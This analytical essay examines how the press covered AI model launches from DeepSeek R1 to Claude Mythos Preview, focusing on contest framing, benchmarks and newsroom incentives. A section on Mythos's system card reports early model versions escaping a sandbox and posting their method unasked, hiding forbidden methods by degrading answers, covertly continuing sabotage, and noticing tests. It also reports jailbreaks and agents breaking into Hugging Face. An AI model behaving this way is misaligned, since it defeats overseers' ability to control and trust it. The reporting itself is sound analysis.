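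The Chinese commentaries grouped DeepSeek with five other firms as the "six little dragons of Hangzhou" and hardly celebrated it individually. They presented the six firms' success as the achievement of the whole Chinese people under the Party. Only one commentary discussed the technology at length. Another insisted that China was not pursuing science and technology to fight for "global scientific and technological dominance", though the commentaries also attacked America's "small yard, high walls" policy of restricting key technologies. Articles for Italian readers were bolder. They described American industry's "invincibility" as shaken and presented Nvidia's adoption of DeepSeek's model as a concession.

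Lupano concludes that official media are more assertive when they address foreigners. That may be right, but the two sets of articles aren't quite comparable. The Chinese set contains only commentaries, while the Italian set also includes news reports because there were too few Italian opinion pieces. A news report about a stock-market crash will naturally be more dramatic than an essay about the private sector's duties to the nation.

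### How open release became a national question

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Whether companies should do this is partly a safety question. Outsiders can inspect and improve an open model, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the weights once they are public.

Paris, Guo and Moon, in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, studied 223 articles that discussed openness in AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, USA Today, Le Monde and China Daily. Of these, 79 (35%) appeared in the ten weeks after R1's release, and 35 were entirely about DeepSeek. About two-thirds of China Daily's articles came out in those ten weeks, compared with a fifth of Le Monde's and a seventh of The Washington Post's.

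Paris and colleagues gave each article one main topic. They counted 94 articles on companies and model releases, 43 on governance and ethics, 31 on markets and competition, 25 on security and safety, and 22 on AI development in a particular country. The competition figure is probably too low because they chose the topic from the headline and opening, so an article that began with a release and then moved on to competition counted as a release article.

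Some articles treated openness as a matter of national strategy. An opinion piece in USA Today, headlined "China's DeepSeek may erase America's lead in AI. And wreck your 401(k)", warned that if the government stamped out open-source AI it would risk ceding ground to China. (A 401(k) is an American retirement account, so the headline implied that readers' own savings were at stake.) The argument, if it holds at all, holds however dangerous open models are, because it assumes China will release them anyway. Paris and colleagues see a kind of fatalism in this.

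American companies had made similar arguments before DeepSeek became famous. In 2024 Meta, which was then releasing its Llama models openly, paid for a post in The New York Times whose headline began "As the AI race continues". China Daily consistently praised openness and never mentioned any disagreement about it.

Of all the articles in the collection, 66% mentioned a benefit of openness to society and 32% mentioned a risk. Misuse was the most common specific risk, appearing in 44 articles, while 23 mentioned the loss of control after release. Another 28 mentioned the claim that openness makes AI or the world safer, usually as someone's opinion. These figures are not a reliable measure of R1 coverage in general, because they describe articles about openness and only one of the researchers did the coding.

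### What testers had found

The first safety results for R1 came out too late for the stories about the crash. On 31 January, researchers at the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests they tried on it. The first International AI Safety Report had come out on 29 January, during the argument about Nvidia.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested DeepSeek's chatbot for accuracy. According to Malik, the chatbot made false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time, compared with averages of 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. DeepSeek's chatbot was therefore wrong less often than its rivals, but it also gave good answers less often, 17% of the time compared with their 38%. Malik attributed the failures to answer to Chinese censorship and used the figures to argue that all chatbots are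 unreliable.

Reporters did cover some risks. The Monash article mentions that Australia ordered public servants to delete DeepSeek from government devices over worries about data collection. CSIS raised the model's apparent bias on topics related to China. Both worries depend on DeepSeek being Chinese, so they fit easily into a story about national rivalry. Whether R1 would help someone write malware or make a weapon matters regardless of the company's nationality.

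I know of no count of how many outlets reported the tests or where they placed them. WBHM's report, CSIS's essay and the Monash article don't mention any test of harmful requests, but WBHM's report probably came out before any such test was published.

### GPT-5 and the wrong comparison

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many reporters were disappointed. New Scientist wrote that its "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The New Yorker asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

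None of those lines mentions a rival, but Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in a newsletter about the AI industry, argues that rivalry explains the disappointment. GPT-4 had amazed people in 2023 because they compared it with much older technology. By 2025 companies were launching strong models almost every month, so people compared GPT-5 with whatever Anthropic or Google had just released. It didn't beat all of them at everything, and many people took OpenAI's smaller lead over its competitors as evidence that AI as a whole was slowing down.

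When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter which benchmarks he had in mind, he named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. On HumanEval, a coding test, the scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a second jump as big as the first was impossible on either test. GPT-4 got 33% of the coding problems wrong and GPT-5 got 6.6% wrong, a fivefold reduction in errors.

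A measure without a ceiling gives a fairer comparison. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. At the time, its estimates were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The pace had, if anything, picked up a little, since task length doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Obsolete interprets the estimates as a slight slowdown because the first jump was 33-fold and the second 27-fold, but the second took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first.

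Obsolete is arguing for a position, and its evidence is mostly about programming. It also acknowledges that benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, and cites a METR experiment in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down while making them feel faster. That experiment would have been a good reason to write a sceptical story about GPT-5, but a gain of only a few points on MMLU was not. A year later, GPT-6 Astra's jump in performance on unfamiliar puzzle games was hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress had stalled.

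OpenAI was partly responsible for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something like a PhD adviser on any topic, but the launch had technical bugs and users lost their older models without warning. The name also hurt the model's reception, because reporters were waiting for GPT-5 and the progress had already come out under another name. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced a reasoning model with double-digit gains on some of the hardest maths and science tests, and Obsolete suggests that model might have deserved the name GPT-5 more.

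A story that AI has stalled also implies that people needn't worry much about its safety. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, posted two days after the launch that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, saying it made sense that people were focusing on applications over abstract ideas like AGI. Brundage then posted the rest of his answer, where he said that AI was still advancing very rapidly. According to Obsolete, the newspaper restored the missing part without noting the correction.

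### Gemini 3 and the scoreboard

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, three months after talk that AI progress had hit a wall. An opinion piece in the Milwaukee Independent complained that many outlets that had once promoted OpenAI were now declaring Google the winner and presenting the new Gemini as a decisive leap. A leap in November was hard to reconcile with the claim that progress had stopped in August, but it fit easily into a story about a contest in which OpenAI had stalled and Google had overtaken it.

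The Milwaukee Independent objected that readers saw "scoreboards without understanding the rules of the game". It argued that few could say what the benchmarks tested or whether the results mattered for ordinary use, and that privacy and reliability received little attention. The article gives no counts and quotes no headlines, so it is weak evidence of how common such coverage was. It also ranks the companies itself, arguing that Google is a worse company than OpenAI to trust with personal data.

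Its complaint about the rules has better support. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 AI companies and research groups mentioned in announcing 139 models during 2025, 231 in total. Of these, 63% were each used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

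Developers choose which tests to report in their own model announcements, and they choose different ones, so the announcements lack the common set of questions that an election poll has. Developers also change what they say a test measures. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Some called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases.

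Errors in a test don't seem to stop companies from citing it. In July 2025 a research organisation reported that published science contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after the report. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. I think that describes the effect fairly, but the intent is harder to prove, since a new or specialised test may appear only once because nobody else has used it yet.

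GPQA, one of the most popular benchmarks, is a set of science questions that non-experts can't answer even with internet access. It was created to study how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. For that purpose, a very high score is a warning that checking the model's work is getting harder. Launch announcements present the same score as a mark of quality, and a reporter who copies the results table will too. The study by Baack and colleagues excludes the technical documents where companies report most of their safety tests, so it doesn't show how selective those documents are.

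### Ten days in November 2026

The commercial contest has since become much faster. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* ("The AI race has sped up", 2026), a Hindi newspaper article, counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, or one every three or four days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November.

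The trade site PYMNTS wrote in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that "the frontier changed hands again this week" because Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. An outside firm compiles that index, so it was at least a better basis for comparison than a company's own table. The same article reported that OpenAI was restricting a security model that had found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in the Firefox browser. The restriction could have been a safety story by itself, but PYMNTS covered it as one item in a product round-up.

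When OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed the model had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, reported the test conditions, which a launch-day reporter could also have checked. OpenAI had chosen the conditions and had left nine tasks out of Fable's result because a backup model had handled them. Leaving them out may have been reasonable, and it isn't clear which company it favoured. FORSMILE also noted that the two models charge the same price per unit of text, so the saving must come from Astra using less text or from the way OpenAI set up the test. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), from a Russian-language technology site, repeated the claim as "20 times cheaper" without any of these details.

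InfoCity reported the safety ratings in its second-to-last paragraph, after the benchmark results, the office documents and a radio-controlled car that the model had designed. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The company also rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mixed the frames more evenly. It opens with OpenAI scrapping the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to establish stronger safeguards. It then covers the win over Fable, a "heated battle" between the companies and Anthropic's approaching stock-market debut, before returning to safety with a pause in training and OpenAI's security incidents. Half of its eight paragraphs deal with safety in some way, but they cover earlier problems,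 and the article doesn't mention either of the new model's ratings.

Coverage could be much simpler when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), an article in The American Bazaar, put the safety problem in its headline. A cancelled launch has no benchmark table to report, and the main news was OpenAI's stated reason for cancelling.

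## When coverage leads with danger, does it inform readers or advertise the product?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. The coverage both informed readers and advertised the product. Outside tests later supported much of what Anthropic had claimed. But in the first week reporters had little evidence beyond the company's word, and some of them claimed more than the company had.

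### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Mythos and a plan for using it to find and fix software flaws before attackers found them. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it on their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The page described three that developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times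 without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic also used the page to sell the model. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, gave the price partners would pay afterwards, and claimed the highest coding scores of any model yet developed. It invoked geopolitical competition too, presenting the new abilities as another reason for America and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

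Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was more restrained. Outside testers had found that Mythos could attack small company networks by itself if their security was weak, but the simulated networks in the tests lacked many of the defences that real ones have. Mythos failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs). The security blog flyingpenguin pointed out in *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the card's cybersecurity chapter contains no count of zero-days. The "thousands" came from the announcement and an accompanying blog post.

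### The first week

Fortune had reported on Mythos less than two weeks before its launch. On launch day, SecurityWeek described the model in its own voice as "a step change", which was Anthropic's phrase. Quartz (2026) was more careful and attributed claims about the model's abilities to the company.

The most prominent article was Thomas Friedman's New York Times column *Anthropic’s Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026). Friedman wrote that he would normally have discussed the war with Iran, but instead he warned that every criminal, terrorist group and country would be able to hack any major infrastructure if Mythos became widely available. He said he wasn't exaggerating that children could do it by accident, and imagined some telling their mother they had taken down the power grid after school. Neither of Anthropic's documents supports that, and Mythos had failed against industrial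 control systems, which power grids depend on.

Friedman also treated the release as geopolitics, but not as a contest. He argued that small groups with such tools could endanger America and China more than the two countries endangered each other, and he compared the moment to the arrival of mutually assured destruction. Anthropic had used the danger from such groups to argue for staying ahead, while Friedman wanted the two presidents to discuss it at their summit in Beijing the following month.

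Friedman wrote, "This is not a publicity stunt," citing private talks between technology companies and the Trump administration about the security implications. Those talks suggest that people with inside knowledge took the model seriously, but a company can brief officials about a real danger and still benefit from the publicity. Friedman named only one expert, Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, and quoted nobody who doubted Anthropic's claims.

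Others did express doubts that week. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the sceptics objected to

Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, told the Observer that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate. A false positive is a warning about code that is fine. If 900 of a tool's 1,000 reported flaws are false, somebody has to check all 1,000 to find the 100 real ones. Without a comparison, readers couldn't know how many of the flaws an older tool would have caught. Khlaaf added that withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image, because Anthropic could present the lack of independent evaluation as a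 public service.

The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. According to Schneier, Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. He called this impressive but incomplete, since nobody outside the company knew how many false alarms the unfiltered output contained. Similar models that find nearly every real bug, he wrote, also report plausible ones in patched code. This is a bigger weakness than the small number of reviews, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* emphasized. If Anthropic chose the 198 cases at random, they are enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about five percentage points.

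Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had turned off "sandboxing" for the demonstration. He was right about the main browser test, which used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and let it try five times with each group to build a working attack. Firefox's developers had already fixed the bugs, and almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs.

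Supporters often quoted the result as a 72% success rate for Mythos against 1% for Opus 4.6. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this comparison "selective and misleading". It indicates which model was better at the task, and Mythos still did better than the older models after Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs. But 72% is not the rate at which Mythos could break into somebody's browser. Anthropic disclosed all these conditions in the system card, so reporters could have included them on the first day.

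The sandbox objection doesn't cover every case. The programmer Simon Willison quoted an example from Anthropic's technical blog in which Mythos chained four vulnerabilities into an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox. But this was a single example chosen by Anthropic, with no success rate.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, objected mainly to the alarm. He argued that many readers of Friedman's column thought the ability to find and exploit flaws was new. But researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known vulnerabilities they gave it, and Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days. Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. He quoted a commentator who likened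 Anthropic's launches to Apple's, except that "the product is existential dread".

Newport was right that the ability predated Mythos, but the benchmark he used, CyberGym, is weaker evidence that the improvement was incremental. The share of tasks failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, which makes the improvement sound much less incremental. CyberGym also tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, so it doesn't measure how well Mythos finds unknown ones.

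### One experiment, cited several times

Marcus and Newport both argued that cheap, freely available models could do much of what Mythos had done. Newport cited three findings: a report by the chief executive of Hugging Face, an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, and Schneier's conclusion that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws. A commenter pointed out that the first two came from the same experiment, run by Fort's company, AISLE. Schneier had also relied on that experiment.

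*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, examines that experiment. AISLE gave eight models the relevant pieces of code and hints about what to look for. All eight found a simple flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Another company, Semgrep, told models to look for vulnerabilities in the right files but gave no hints, and none found either flaw. AISLE argues that software can divide a large program into small pieces and have cheap models check them all. That may work, and AISLE later found the FreeBSD flaw again this way, but it did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

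AISLE sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, and the essay reports that Schneier advises the company. Readers who distrusted Anthropic's claims because it had something to sell had the same reason to be wary of AISLE's.

### What outside tests found

The most useful early test came from the UK AI Security Institute, because it is a government body with no competing product. Its researchers had Mythos attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and Airbus Protect (2026) reports that no earlier model had done so. That success rate is worrying if an attacker can try again. But networks built for such tests usually have outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody is defending them, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could get into a well-protected bank.

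Results on real software were mixed. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and Mythos had found 271 of them. A Mythos scan found one minor vulnerability in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainer called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in cURL, which is also much smaller than a browser.

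SecurityWeek reported that in tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos was extremely good at auditing source code but less good at confirming that an attack would work, and tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known browser bugs into attacks, Mythos gained full control with 16 to 18 of 41 bugs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with one or two. But GPT-5.5, which was already public, was about as good at general hacking and cost less to run.

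Cloudflare, which protects websites, partly answered Khlaaf's question about false alarms. It found that AI models asked to look for bugs report them whether or not the code has any, and that vague suspicions vastly outnumber solid findings. Mythos was a clear improvement, especially at proving that a flaw was real. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That is the company's own count, but together with the Firefox results it makes the "thousands" claimed in April fairly believable.

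Some of the more dramatic stories turned out to be wrong. A viral claim that Mythos had hacked America's National Security Agency came from a senator's remark about a test. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the agency had used Mythos to probe its own classified networks in a controlled exercise.

### Was it caution or marketing?

The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions during the year and the full model in November. According to the Straits Times column, nothing happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI.

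Three of the GPT-2 announcement's authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accuses them of repeating "scare, hype, release" for seven years. He wrote it in June 2026, just after Anthropic had released a Mythos-class model to the public with added safeguards.

Given the precedent, Anthropic's leaders probably knew how much attention a withheld model attracts. That doesn't show that they were insincere on either occasion. A company that feared misuse would also announce the danger, delay, add safeguards and then release. Anthropic had also said in April that it eventually wanted people to use such models widely, so the June release is consistent with either fear of misuse or a wish for publicity. Unlike OpenAI, which was predicting how people might misuse convincing text, Anthropic could point to specific flaws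 that developers then had to fix.

Masnick (2026) reports in Techdirt that somebody soon found a way around the new model's safeguards and that the government responded with export controls. This suggests that Anthropic may have released the model too early, which would reflect more on its judgement than its motives. That is a different criticism from saying that the April warning was false.

Some people saw the delay as evidence of good faith. Bau (2026), in *Dario's weird race to the top*, argued that Anthropic had paused when there was real money to be made and OpenAI was competing fiercely. Giving up revenue is better evidence of sincerity than a press release, but outsiders don't know how much revenue Anthropic gave up. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* cites an OpenAI memo claiming that Anthropic was short of computing power. The claim comes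 from a competitor, but if it is true, Anthropic might have struggled to offer Mythos to everyone anyway.

The same newsletter called the timing suspicious, because Anthropic had recently leaked some of its own source code and users were complaining about its coding assistant. Anthropic could have chosen the launch date to bury bad news, but it didn't invent the model for that purpose, because staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Marcus also noted that the company's valuation jumped after the announcement, but that doesn't prove Anthropic issued the warning to raise its valuation.

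According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. The company was free to choose, so either motive is possible, and it could easily have had both. Masnick thought the truth probably lay between hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him that the tool was useful but "not magical".

### The danger that got less attention

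Friedman, Marcus and Newport disagreed about how dangerous Mythos was, but they mostly argued about the same danger, that someone would use it to attack computers. The system card has 7 pages on cybersecurity and 91 on the alignment assessment, which is about the model's own behaviour.

Anthropic said Mythos was its best-aligned model but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more damage in the rare cases when it misbehaves. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher got an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. The model then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

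In a few other cases, early versions tried to hide what they had done. One obtained an exact answer by a forbidden method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted shouldn't be too accurate. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use the model widely, but it missed the most worrying behaviour. The company said the severe incidents all involved early versions and that the final model was much improved.

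*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argued that policymakers should pay more attention to this evidence than to the headlines about hacking. It also drew on a less publicised test by the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos didn't start sabotaging its assigned work unprompted, but when testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it carried on about twice as often as earlier models, usually covertly. Separately, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos had privately considered whether it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

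Nobody seems to have counted how much coverage each danger received, but hacking probably got more. Anthropic built its announcement around hacking, with famous partners, a large number and a remedy already under way. The loss-of-control findings were deep in a 244-page document, were harder to explain and had no comparable remedy. If so, even reporters who led with danger were mostly covering the danger Anthropic chose to promote.

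An opinion piece syndicated by ArcaMax said that Mythos had "already escaped at least once on its own", but a simulated user had told it to try. Such mistakes can also flatter the company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Khlaaf argued in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that headlines about machines going "rogue" made the models look extremely powerful and excused OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering.

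### The "AI panic" argument

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology coverage, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the press gave far too much space to warnings that AI could kill everyone after ChatGPT's release. She partly blames commercial incentives. A Guardian journalist said his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on the best cases.

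More distinctively, she argues that reporters leave out who is behind the warnings. Many come from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, whose wealthy donors have funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She wants journalists to say who is warning and who pays for their work, cover possibilities other than utopia and apocalypse, avoid describing AI as if it had human motives, and quote more moderate experts.

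Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives the best answer. Researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which he directed, found in 2018 that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies likewise found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and Nielsen concedes that early British headlines about generative AI were closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes.

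Weiss-Blatt and Nielsen are partly measuring different things. Weiss-Blatt's strongest examples are articles that many people read, while Nielsen's figures describe what newspapers published. A few widely read articles about extinction could shape the debate even if most AI coverage was positive business news. Her further claim that such articles distort public beliefs needs evidence from readers, which experimenters have since gathered.

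Knowing who funds a warning is useful, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. Reporters should also disclose the commercial interests of everyone involved. In the Mythos story, that would have meant mentioning Anthropic's planned share sale, AISLE's competing product and Schneier's role as its adviser.

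## Why do newsrooms choose the contest?

Reporters who cover a launch as a contest probably do so because the company has given them a ranking and they have a few hours to write. There is good evidence that AI news depends heavily on company sources. But nobody seems to have directly studied why reporters choose one frame over the other, so part of the explanation has to come from research on elections and from what journalists say about their own work.

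### Conflict, a winner and a number

Editors like conflict and a clear result, and a benchmark table provides both, along with a number for the headline. The evidence that this matters comes from political news, not AI coverage. Before the 2000 presidential election, the political scientists Shanto Iyengar, Helmut Norpoth and Kyu Hahn gave American voters a CD of campaign news and recorded what they opened. Reports on the horse race and strategy were more popular than those on the issues. Johanna Dunaway and Regina Lawrence later found that American newspapers used the game frame more when a race was close. If AI coverage works the same way, a narrow gap at the top of a benchmark should produce more contest stories than a wide one, but nobody seems to have checked.

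Reporters also like stories with characters. In the New York Times articles from January to March 2024 that Tech Policy Press examined, reporters portrayed some actors as heroes and others as villains, and set Anthropic against OpenAI and the United States against China.

Audience appetite can't be the whole explanation, because stories about danger attract readers too, as the Guardian journalist whom Weiss-Blatt cites found. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety concerns. Brett Neely, who edits AI coverage at NPR, the American public broadcaster, then noticed much more interest from listeners and from NPR's own programmes. In NPR's *For reporters covering AI* (2026), he recalls editing a basic conversation the following week about why people fear for humanity. Most launches give reporters a benchmark table, but few give them a person and a dramatic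 event for a safety story, as Coxon's resignation did.

### Eight hours of reading

A reporter can find the winner in a benchmark table in a minute. Reading Anthropic's 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview would take about eight hours at two minutes a page, and by then every competitor would have published.

Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, calls speed the biggest problem in AI reporting. "The system rewards what's new to the marketplace," she says in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. She thinks coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked and whether anyone adopted it. Those answers take time, and reporters have usually moved on to the next release. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic describes a "swarming effect" among journalists, who see people discussing something on their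 social media feeds and conclude that the whole world is discussing it.

Felix Simon, who researches AI and news, describes a cycle in which wild promises lead to utopian and dystopian stories, and more nuanced coverage follows some months later. At the pace of releases in autumn 2026, a model may be obsolete before the nuanced coverage begins.

Outside experts are also short of time. Independent evaluators who test models before release told Huo Jingnan, a reporter at NPR, that companies didn't give them long enough. A journalist who phones one of them on launch day may therefore learn little.

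Most of this evidence is testimony rather than measurement. It would help to know whether the same outlets write fewer contest stories a week after a launch than on launch day. In one case, coverage did improve with time. The Next Web repeated OpenAI's misleading comparison of puzzle scores when GPT-6 Astra launched and later corrected it.

### The business pages

AI launches often go to reporters who cover companies and markets. Nielsen cites research showing that Canadian news treats AI more as business than as science and technology. *Media representation of AI in Italy* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026) found a similar pattern in 563 articles that four Italian newspapers printed between May and mid-August 2024. The economic frame dominated at all four, not just at the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. Articles covered which shares might benefit from the boom and described AI in the workplace from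 managers' viewpoint.

During those months the European Union completed its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, but the four newspapers barely examined its contents. They illustrated AI's benefits with specific products, often from Italian start-ups, but treated its risks as distant or philosophical ones, such as machines dominating humanity. The main exception was copyright, where AI threatened the newspapers' own business and they reported the harm concretely.

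Carrer and Chiusi did this work for the Hermes Center, which campaigns for digital rights, and their summary gives no percentages for the frames. An economic story also isn't necessarily about a contest, and none of these studies recorded which desk wrote each article. It is plausible that business reporters prefer to frame releases as a contest, but nobody has shown that they do.

A newspaper's politics may affect its choice of frame as much as which desk covers the story. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of British coverage by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. A story about a geopolitical contest fits the interests of right-leaning outlets better.

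### Who supplies the quotes

The same study tied most British AI articles to industry products and announcements. Industry sources outnumbered government ones by six to one, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018).

A reporter who quotes a professor may still be quoting someone with industry ties. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in 114 news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in America. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The study's statistical model associated industry ties with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and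 21 times as many in America, although both estimates were very uncertain. Publicity departments may have made these scholars famous, or companies may have hired scholars who were already famous.

One British technology journalist reported receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others strongly denied doing so. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets, and one described reworking quotes from other people's articles. Finding a new expert takes time and might not produce a usable quote, so reporters return to the same people. In each country, ten scholars received at least 70% of the mentions.

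More recent figures support this. Tech Policy Press found that 67% of the people quoted in its New York Times sample worked in commercial technology. The newspaper called some of them "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". CARMA found that chief executives were the most prominent commentators, despite being among the least trusted.

A much larger study covers 37,954 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, Britain and America. Businesses and other economic actors appeared in about 85% of the articles. *Supplementary Materials for 'Echoes of influence'* (García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín, 2026) explains that a language model listed every organisation an article mentioned. A newspaper can mention Google without quoting anyone who works there, so 85% overstates how often companies act as sources.

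All this is strong evidence that companies shape AI news, but weaker evidence that they push it towards the contest. A company might prefer an article that doesn't mention its competitors. With Mythos, Anthropic promoted a story about danger, and reporters wrote it. Dependence on companies probably explains their influence over the frame better than it explains which frame they choose.

### Covering China from a distance

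The obstacles Viola Zhou described in reporting on DeepSeek suggest that access to sources is another cause. Chinese executives are much harder to reach than American politicians and investors, many of whom talk about a race.

Translation can also make Chinese plans look like part of a contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". In English, AGI often sounds like the end point of a race, so a reporter who relies on translations could easily read a Chinese plan for useful, widely applicable software as a plan to reach AGI first.

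This explanation applies only to the geopolitical contest, and it rests on a few people's experience. Nobody seems to have compared articles by reporters who read Chinese with articles by those who don't.

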